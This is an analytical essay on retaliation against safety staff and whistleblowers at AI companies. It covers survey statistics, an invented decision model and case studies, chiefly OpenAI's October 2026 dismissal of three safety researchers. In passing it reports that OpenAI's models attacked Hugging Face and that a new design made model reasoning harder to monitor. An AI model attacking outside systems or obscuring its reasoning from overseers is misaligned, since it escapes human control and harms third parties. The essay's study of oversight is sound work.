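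Dey and colleagues found professional networking profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took 1.1 years on average to start another job. Most recovered fairly well. The new job was at least as good as the old one in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed. But 35% changed industry, which would be a serious loss to a researcher who wants to work on frontier AI.

The researchers compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar positions at the same firm. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so they would have missed a large pay cut if the whistleblower stayed in the same house. The loss is small compared with the equity that some AI researchers could forfeit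 in a day.

Surveys of ordinary employees give lower rates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 46% of people who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, including those who suffered it after only some of their reports. In the 2011 US edition the figure was 22%, according to the CFA Institute. The organisation has since changed its questions and added many countries, so the difference does not necessarily mean that retaliation has doubled.

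Question wording can change the result even within one survey. Among federal employees who said others had identified them as the source of a report, about 36% told the Merit Systems Protection Board that managers had punished or threatened them. When the board asked what had happened as a result of the report, 21.6% said they had suffered a reprisal and 13.3% said they had been threatened. Another 44% said nothing had happened to them, and 7% said management had given them credit.

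Official findings of retaliation are much rarer. OSHA, the US agency that investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, completed 3,649 cases in fiscal year 2023 and found merit in 23, or 0.6%. It dismissed 2,154 cases, complainants withdrew 562, and 868 ended in a settlement.

### Why none of these is a rate for AI companies

The figures range from 0.6% to 82% mainly because the sources counted different groups of people. Dyck and colleagues started with scandals big enough to hurt a large company's share price. The ethics survey started with anyone who had reported misconduct at work, including minor misconduct that a supervisor can resolve the same day. OSHA started with people who had already complained of retaliation, so its figures cannot show how many people who report wrongdoing face retaliation.

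The surveys and OSHA also used different standards of proof. A survey respondent only has to believe that a manager punished her. She may be wrong, or she may not notice real retaliation, such as a bad reference. OSHA requires evidence, and the employee must have made the kind of report that a particular law protects. A settlement does not establish whether retaliation occurred, because some employers pay to end weak claims and some employees accept small sums for strong ones.

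Nobody has tracked the careers of a sample of safety staff at AI companies. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published 22, of which 16 involved anonymous insiders. Of the six named whistleblowers, three founded organisations and one still works for the company they complained about. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after raising safety concerns at Tesla but remains unemployed. Their stories are useful to someone facing a similar choice, but they can't show how often evaluators at AI developers face retaliation, because the six were chosen for having public stories and include former staff of Tesla and Facebook.

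AIWI has also designed a survey to find out what stops AI insiders from speaking up. The survey could measure fear, but to calculate a rate of retaliation, researchers would have to count everyone who objected, including those whose managers responded well. They would then have to compare the objectors' later pay, promotions and departures with those of colleagues in similar jobs who had not objected. The companies already hold most of these records.

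### One decision in numbers

Suppose an evaluator believes a launch should wait two weeks for another test. All the numbers here are invented. She thinks an objection has a 10% chance of delaying the launch and a 20% chance of costing her $500,000 in equity and pay. She would give up $600,000 to guarantee the delay. Objecting is therefore worth $60,000 to her (10% of $600,000) but has an expected cost of $100,000 (20% of $500,000), so she says nothing.

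| Situation | Chance of a delay | Her chance of punishment | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She objects alone | 10% | 20% | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$40,000 |
| Retaliation is half as likely | 10% | 10% | $60,000 | $50,000 | +$10,000 |
| Success is twice as likely | 20% | 20% | $120,000 | $100,000 | +$20,000 |
| Ten people object and the company may punish one | 10% | 2% | $60,000 | $10,000 | +$50,000 |
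| Ten people object and the company may punish all | 10% | 20% | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$40,000 |

Halving the risk of retaliation changes her mind, and so does doubling the chance of success. At first she would have objected only if a guaranteed delay were worth more than $1 million to her (a $100,000 expected loss divided by a 10% chance of success). Either change lowers that threshold to $500,000. A company that wants to hear more objections can therefore act on more of them as well as punish fewer.

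There is some evidence that people consider both the risk of retaliation and whether anyone will act on their report. At least 43% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that federal employees cared more about whether their agency would act than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. But that answer sounds nobler in a survey, and federal jobs are unusually secure, so fear may well matter more at an AI company.

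Sharing the objection helps if the company would punish only one person, because each of the ten then bears a tenth of the risk. It doesn't help if the company would punish all ten, though dismissing that many evaluators at once would cripple most testing teams. The table also doesn't account for the possibility that ten people are more persuasive than one.

Each of the ten might still prefer to let the others sign. Suppose ten signatures give the objection a 30% chance of success and nine give it 29%. The last signature is then worth $6,000 to the person adding it (1% of $600,000), but has an expected cost of $10,000. If everyone reasons like this, nobody signs. The group can avoid this by agreeing that no signature counts until all ten people have signed. Each signature then makes the difference between no objection and a 30% chance of a delay, which is worth $180,000 to the signer.

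People weigh more than the expected loss. A person with a mortgage and a visa may fear a 20% chance of losing $500,000 far more than a certain loss of $100,000. Another may object out of duty, whatever the odds, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons.

Some people stay quiet to keep their influence. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, describes a study that the company Gladstone AI did for the US State Department, in which staff at leading AI companies shared safety concerns in private. Many thought they would probably lose their say in later decisions if they went public. That can be a good reason to object privately instead of publicly, but it is a worse reason not to object at all, because an evaluator who stays silent to keep her influence for the next launch will face the same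 choice then.

### How one punishment silences many people

The chilling effect works by raising people's estimates of their own risk. To continue the invented example, suppose fifty evaluators care about a delay as much as she does, but think an objection carries only a 5% chance of punishment. The expected cost is $25,000 and the expected benefit is $60,000, so any of them would object to a launch that worried them. The company then dismisses one of them after an objection, and the others raise their estimate to 15%. Their expected cost is now $75,000, which exceeds the benefit, so the other 49 would no longer object.

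Fear of retaliation can outlast the manager who caused it. If nobody objects, a new manager who would welcome objections gets no chance to show it. The company also has nobody to punish, so its rate of retaliation falls to zero even though staff are still afraid. Staff are more likely to hear about a colleague who lost her job than about one who filed a report and went back to work as usual.

Many people fear retaliation even though nobody has punished them. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that a third of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct. Outten & Golden is an employment law firm that represents employees, so it has an interest in this result. But the 2011 ethics survey also found fear of retaliation, which 46% of those who saw wrongdoing and did not report it gave as a reason.

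Even a justified dismissal can deter colleagues from speaking up, because they react to what they believe about it. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on staff, according to Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. NPR reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. If OpenAI is right, colleagues who know the details may feel safe, but those who know only that three outspoken people have gone may not. A company often can't show them its evidence without revealing more confidential information.

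Efforts to find leakers may frighten people in a similar way. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and documents, and used it to work out which employees had access to information leaked to the press. A company with valuable secrets has good reasons to look for leaks, but an employee considering an anonymous report can't be sure that such a tool won't identify her.

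Even asking about reporting channels can feel risky. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies* felt uncomfortable asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal channels. Other AI companies have published their whistleblowing policies, so this reaction is not typical of the whole industry.

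Some employees have more reason to fear retaliation than others. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, companies retaliated against senior and junior staff similarly, but junior staff bore most of the lasting financial costs. At an AI company, the people most cautious about objecting are likely to be junior evaluators, visa holders and anyone with a large unvested equity grant. Those who still object will tend to care unusually strongly or have been planning to leave anyway. This makes it easier for a manager to dismiss objectors as zealots or malcontents, even when many of their quieter colleagues agree with them.

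A low number of complaints is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose one company has ten breaches a year and its staff report half of them, while another has a hundred and its staff report one in twenty. Both companies receive five reports. General figures on how often people report misconduct vary too much to tell the two apart. In the 2023 ethics survey, 72% of employees who saw misconduct said they had reported it. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, a Gallup analysis by Wetherell and Pendell, gives a figure of 40%, although about nine in ten people in an earlier Gallup survey had said they would report misconduct.

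To tell the two companies apart, we need a count of breaches that doesn't depend on complaints. For example, a reviewer could take a random sample of past launches and check whether each team had run the required tests. If the reviewer found many unreported breaches, fear would be one explanation, but staff might also have failed to notice the breaches or thought them too minor to mention. The reviewer could use an anonymous survey to ask staff which it was.

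## Telling retaliation from legitimate discipline

The reason a company gives for dismissing an internal enforcer may be genuine or a pretext. It can be a pretext even if the employee did commit the breach, if the company overlooks the same breach in everyone else. In a mixed-motive case, both a legitimate reason for discipline and a desire to punish the employee for enforcing policy affect what the company does.

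Retaliation is harder to judge when a legitimate reason also contributed to the punishment. The question is what the company would have done about the same breach if the employee had never objected to anything. If it would have only warned her for the breach but instead dismissed her, her objection explains the harsher punishment. Laws differ on how large a part the objection must have played for the dismissal to count as retaliation.

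A retaliatory motive can also influence a case well before anyone chooses a penalty. Most employees have broken some minor rule, so a security team that reads one person's messages for long enough will probably find a breach. The executive who signs the dismissal may bear no grudge and be responding sincerely to real breaches, but the team may have looked for them only because a manager with a grudge asked it to.

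### Five kinds of evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it is easy to overrate when the employee's job is to object. If a product engineer reports one breach in five years and loses his job a week later, the timing is suspicious. But an evaluator who objects every three weeks will have objected recently whenever she is dismissed, whatever the reason. The date the company learned of the misconduct it cites is more informative. If her manager knew about it for a year and acted only after she blocked a launch, the misconduct is a poor explanation for her dismissal.

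The treatment of comparable employees is usually better evidence. Suppose an investigation finds that 12 people discussed their work on an unapproved messaging app, and that three of them are known critics of a launch. The company dismisses the three critics and one other person. Only nine of the 495 possible groups of four include all three critics, so a random choice would produce this result about 2% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation, although the critics may have revealed more than the others did. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because they hear about the people who lost their jobs but not about those who got a warning.

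An employer that changes its stated reason also invites suspicion. If a company first tells an employee that it is abolishing his job and later tells reporters that he was bad at it, one of those reasons was probably not the main one. A company that first cites "security" and later describes a copied file has only added detail. A vague reason is easy to keep consistent because it fits almost any set of facts.

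Written procedure matters for a similar reason. A company that normally puts an allegation in writing, hears the employee's answer, and has an uninvolved manager decide should be able to explain why it skipped those steps for an enforcer. Sometimes it can, such as when it believes someone is leaking secrets and wants to cut off that person's access before holding a hearing.

Finally, the company may never have enforced the rule before. Any enforced rule has a first case, and an expensive leak is a good reason to get stricter. But a company that has really become stricter should treat the next offender the same way, even if management likes that person.

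### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two outside organisations examine its internal records: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does safety research. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, as well as on monitorability, which means keeping models in a state where people can follow what they are doing. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing down AI development so that safety can catch up. The open letter that more than a thousand AI company staff signed in July adopted the term.

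Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and could not see everything the models had written. If an investigator asks a liaison about something that happened in May, a full answer helps the investigation but may go beyond what the company agreed to share.

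METR published its findings on 26 August. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported on the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. The design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

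The team reportedly found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and Constantin reports that disappearing messages were switched on. OpenAI suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. That same month, all three had posted publicly in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), relaying reports by CNBC and TechCrunch.

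OpenAI dismissed them on or about 1 October. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. By his account, the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and it gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

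Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

### What each side said in public

In its first public explanation, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported on 1 October. On 7 October, OpenAI circulated a memo from an unnamed research leader who praised their contributions to safety. The leader denied that the company had dismissed them for raising concerns, writing, "We have always encouraged that and always will."

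The next day the three published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for *The Information* or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak believed he had followed company policies and norms, which the company was still developing during the investigation. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and to continue letting its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders.

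OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and would still bring in outside evaluators. It told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

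### The argument for OpenAI

The company has not set out a full defence, but a strong one would run as follows.

1. Details of how a leading model works are valuable, and could do harm if rivals or hostile governments obtained them.
2. A company can protect such details only if staff share them through channels it controls, however trustworthy the recipient may be.
3. The three repeatedly handled sensitive information outside those channels.
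4. Some of the messages had deleted themselves, so OpenAI could not find out what it had lost, and could no longer trust the people who sent them.
5. OpenAI would have dismissed anyone who did the same, whatever they thought about safety.

AI companies have a real need for secrecy. Unlike a model's weights, which are an enormous file, an idea about its design may fit in a text message. Shortly before the dismissals, according to Free Press Journal, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Even a well-meaning safety researcher at another organisation may have a badly secured phone. A company can also reasonably want the final say on what counts as sensitive, because an employee who removes details on his own judgement may not know which of the remaining ones a competitor would find useful.

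The claims about what the three did and how OpenAI would have treated others are much weaker, because OpenAI has published no evidence for either. The disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but many people, especially security-minded ones, use them for all their conversations. The messages also have no obvious connection to Wang's access to an inbox.

### The argument for the researchers

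The researchers' case can also be put as a series of premises.

1. Talking to outside experts was part of their work.
2. Managers knew about these contacts and supported them.
3. OpenAI has never told them which confidential information they disclosed.
4. An employer that had found a real breach would at least describe it to the person it was accusing.
5. All three had pressed for things that could cost OpenAI money, such as slower development and models that are easier to monitor.
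6. Their safety work is therefore the likeliest reason for their dismissal.

The claim about Korbak's duties is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had made him a contact for METR. OpenAI had also benefited from that work, citing the METR and Redwood investigation when it answered questions from Congress on 31 August. The claim about Balesni rests more on the letter, which describes support from board members and executives who would be easy to ask. The claim applies least to Wang, whose stated offence had nothing to do with outside evaluators.

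OpenAI's silence towards the three is the most suspicious part of its conduct. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold details of a leak from reporters, but a poor one for withholding them from the alleged leaker, who already knows the secret. The silence could be innocent, since lawyers who expect a lawsuit often advise an employer to say as little as possible, and a detailed accusation can reveal how a security team detects leaks. But neither concern would have stopped OpenAI from naming the policy.

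Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A company alarmed by a leak could dismiss three innocent people because they looked like plausible suspects, without caring about their opinions on safety. That would be unjust and might frighten their colleagues just as much, but it would be a mistake rather than retaliation. The researchers' evidence of a hasty and opaque process supports this explanation about as well as it supports theirs.

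### Applying the evidence

The timing fits both accounts, because METR's findings and the article in *The Information* appeared within a week of each other, and an inquiry that began in September could have been a response to either. Wang had advocated pacing since at least July. It would help to know when and why the security team first took an interest in each of the three. If the team started with a list of everyone who had access to Astra's design and narrowed it, the inquiry looks like an ordinary search for a leaker. If someone gave the team the three names at the start, it matters a great deal who that was.

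OpenAI did not respond to the July letter with mass dismissals, so opinions alone were evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. But most signatories were not also talking to outside investigators. The right comparison is with staff who did something similar but were not known for their views on safety, such as a product engineer who discussed work over Signal with a friend at another company. OpenAI has not revealed how many phones it asked to inspect, whose they were, or whether it found other employees with disappearing messages and did not punish them.

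Since 1 October, OpenAI has consistently given the same general reason, the handling of sensitive information. That public reason conflicts with what the three say they heard in private. Korbak recalls hearing only about METR, but OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when answering Forlini's questions. If his memory is accurate, the company gave him a narrower reason than it gave the press, and one that would have been more embarrassing to publish. His is the only public account of that meeting, so notes taken by anyone else in the room would be useful.

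Little is known about the procedure. OpenAI calls its investigation thorough but has not disclosed who ran it, whether the three could answer the findings, or whether anyone outside their reporting line reviewed the decision. It is also unclear what gave the company the right to inspect personal phones, and whether the three felt free to refuse. OpenAI calls the rules clear, while the three describe policies that were still being written. Both may be right if the general confidentiality rule was old and clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an investigation by outsiders.

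OpenAI had enforced its confidentiality rules before. It dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, and *Wired* reported in February 2026 that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. These cases show that the company doesn't reserve this penalty for critics. But trading on secrets for profit is quite different from discussing safety with an outside researcher. And one of the researchers dismissed in 2024 says he was punished for a warning about security.

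The evidence differs between the three cases, and the right answer may differ too. Wang's account is the easiest to check because her request to IT and her message to the executive should both be dated. If they exist and match her account, a single mistaken click is a weak reason to dismiss her, and OpenAI would need to show what else she did. Korbak says the company openly objected to how he did the enforcement part of his job, so looking for a hidden motive may not help. His case depends on what he told METR and whether his instructions allowed it. If they did, OpenAI punished him for enforcement, whatever it called the offence.

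Greenblatt could say what he received, but even a firm denial that any of it was confidential could not settle the matter. He would have reasons to protect himself and the three, and he might not know which details OpenAI considers secret.

OpenAI's later conduct will provide some evidence. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. If OpenAI gives Korbak's successor the same freedom to talk to METR, it will be harder to believe that the company objected to openness itself.

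### Questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

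The answers to these questions would supply much of the missing evidence, but the lawmakers had already partly made up their minds. They described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. The three have not said that they reported any wrongdoing to Greenblatt or METR, and they deny sharing anything confidential.

The letter also had little force, because the Democrats were in the minority and could not make OpenAI's executives testify. In August, Casar had sent the company 23 questions about its security incidents, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI replied a week late, and Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because the company had not released its logs. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the October letter by the deadline, or whether any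 of the three has brought a legal claim.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is a borderline case. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental impact. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions, such as learning who had objected, and said that if Google would not meet them she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minorities.

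Google said it was accepting Gebru's resignation, and doing so immediately because parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said Google had fired her. Both descriptions are partly accurate, since she had raised the possibility of leaving but Google chose the date without her agreement.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted their paper for internal review a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His response suggests that Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard, though one researcher's experience can't show how the company treated hundreds of other papers.

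Gebru was publishing research Google disliked, not applying a company safety rule to a colleague. Even if Google punished her for the paper, she was closer to a dissenter than an internal enforcer. The case is still useful because the same pattern of selective review could just as easily stop an evaluator's report.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, along with a colleague. The Information first reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) by 2027 or 2028, which he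 thought was already public knowledge.

He also described an earlier dispute in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with some board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He said that when the company dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again.

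If that is accurate, it is a clear example of mixed motives, because he would have received only a warning for the document and was dismissed because of the memo. But OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, had led to his departure. His account of the conversation is specific and would be easy to disprove with a record of it, but it comes from only one party to the dispute.

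### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleged that it had dismissed him in September, days after he made his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. He said he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

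Figure called the allegations false and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. But according to the complaint, Figure told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. If so, the company went from a reason that didn't blame him to one that did, which is the kind of change that should worry an observer most. An employer may also give a departing employee a gentler reason to spare his feelings, then give the real one when he sues. His performance reviews, particularly any from before he began to complain, would help show whether poor performance was the real reason.

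Gruendel fits the definition of an internal enforcer better than anyone else here apart from Korbak, because his job was to make the company's products meet safety standards.

### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president responsible for product policy, including rules on what users could do with its products. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed her the month before, after she opposed a planned mode that would let adults generate erotica with ChatGPT. She had reportedly worried about harm to users and about whether OpenAI could keep the material away from children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

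The stated reason here is unrelated to safety, so an observer can't test it by asking whether a safety rule was clear or whether Beiermeister exceeded her duties. The relevant evidence would be the colleague's complaint, the date he made it, what the investigators found, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar complaints. None of it is public, with good reason, since publishing it would expose both Beiermeister and the man who complained. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether an allegation of this kind is true or a pretext.

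### What the cases have in common

All of these people had objected before they lost their jobs. But journalists took an interest in them because they had objected, so their cases are very weak evidence that objecting makes dismissal more likely.

In each case the employer denied that the departure was linked to the objection, and it held nearly all the records that could be used to check this. Of the dismissed employees, only Gruendel is known to have taken his dispute to court, where a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages and personnel files. Public statements will probably never resolve the other cases, because a company has little to gain from releasing records that support a former employee, and the law may prevent it from releasing records that support its own account.

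The stated reasons have much less in common. Google cited an email, Figure poor performance, and OpenAI a discrimination complaint against Beiermeister. Only the cases of Aschenbrenner and the researchers dismissed in October 2026 centred on confidential information. In their defence, Aschenbrenner and Balesni each said that he had removed the sensitive parts himself before sharing material with outsiders. These two disputes at OpenAI, more than two years apart, may mean that the company finds leaks a convenient charge against safety researchers, or that its safety researchers talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do and so break a strict rule more often. A list of everyone OpenAI has disciplined for mishandling information, with their jobs and penalties, would do much to show which explanation is right.

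## Resignations and exit agreements as evidence

A company that dismisses someone usually gives a reason that outsiders can try to test, but the only explanation for a resignation is often the employee's own, and many people leave without giving one.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes the choice an internal enforcer faces. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes an objection harder to ignore, but if leaving is easy, people may not bother to object. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

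He also saw that leaving doesn't protect people from every kind of harm. A driver who dislikes one make of car can buy another and forget about the first, but a safety researcher who thinks her employer may cause a catastrophe is no safer after she resigns, so she has a reason to keep objecting from outside. This may be why some AI researchers announce their resignations in long public posts.

A resignation is weak evidence of retaliation because people resign for many other reasons. An evaluator may resign because her manager punished her for raising an objection, or because the manager listened but changed nothing. She may also dislike the company's strategy, be exhausted, have enough money to stop working, or have a better offer from a rival, and several of these reasons may apply at once.

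Resignation counts alone can't establish whether a company retaliates, because they omit people who leave quietly, whether contented or frightened. Five safety researchers leaving in a year could be a protest or ordinary turnover, depending on how many the company employs and how many other staff left.

### What people said when they left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained publicly about a shortage of computing power when he left in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman thanked him and wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do". Leike joined Anthropic the same month. He complained that OpenAI's leaders had other priorities, but did not say that the company had withheld computing power to punish anyone for enforcing a rule.

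Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By Turner's account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Google's decision to sign a contract he opposed did not in itself harm his career.

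Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, where he worked mainly on forecasting. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he later wrote that he had lost confidence "that the company would behave responsibly" in trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was a prediction about how OpenAI's leaders would act, which he could make without seeing anyone break a rule. No record from 2024 could show whether he was right.

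Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October because he thought he would be more useful outside the industry. He explained in an essay that he wanted to be less biased and to publish more freely. He considered some limits on publication reasonable for a company, but OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. OpenAI said it supported his decision.

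Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon had worked on training models at OpenAI, then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and Anthropic's staff had, but felt locked in a race.

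The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. In an interview for Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

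Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern among employees increases with seniority. No report has emerged that Anthropic punished either of them, but they were describing a danger that the company acknowledges, and they accused no colleague of a breach.

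Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's resignation (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Days later, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced them, because Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced similar worries just before he resigned.

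On 5 October, Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Council speaker Julie Menin called such witnesses whistleblowers who deserved protection. Most of what Coxon said was closer to dissent than to whistleblowing, but company records could test one of his claims, that the companies now leave most of their coding to AI and that employees have stopped reviewing the results closely. Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI for taking days to discover its models' attack on Hugging Face, but he had left the company more than two years before the attack and was not an eyewitness.

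Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the New York City Council that their companies were focused on safety. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could control it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

None of the five alleged in these statements that an employer had punished them for enforcing a safety rule. Kokotajlo's case comes closest, because OpenAI's exit terms put his equity at risk. But OpenAI used those terms for departing staff in general, including people who had never objected to anything.

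### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer.

1. When an employee joined, she signed a confidentiality agreement. She also received part of her pay as equity.
2. When she left, OpenAI sent her a second agreement. It permanently barred her from criticising the company, from doing anything that might harm its finances or reputation, and from revealing that the agreement existed.
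3. She had to decide quickly. In two cases that Piper examined, the offer expired after seven days.
4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, she risked losing equity that had already vested, possibly worth millions of dollars.

Vested equity normally belongs to the employee, but OpenAI's terms required departing employees to promise silence to keep it. AIWI reports that this requirement appears to have been common in the company's exit agreements since 2017.

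A secret agreement of this kind can make a company look safer than it is. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 20 of them have a serious safety complaint, and 10 of those 20 would speak publicly if they could. If nine of the ten sign the agreement, the public hears one complaint instead of ten. Outsiders who don't know about the agreement will probably conclude that hardly anyone had a complaint.

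Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had roughly $2 million at stake. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wanted to retain his "ability to criticize the company in the future", although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, said in June that he had also refused, giving up an offer of equity worth close to $1 million. Few others are known to have refused. According to a LessWrong post, more than 500 people may have signed.

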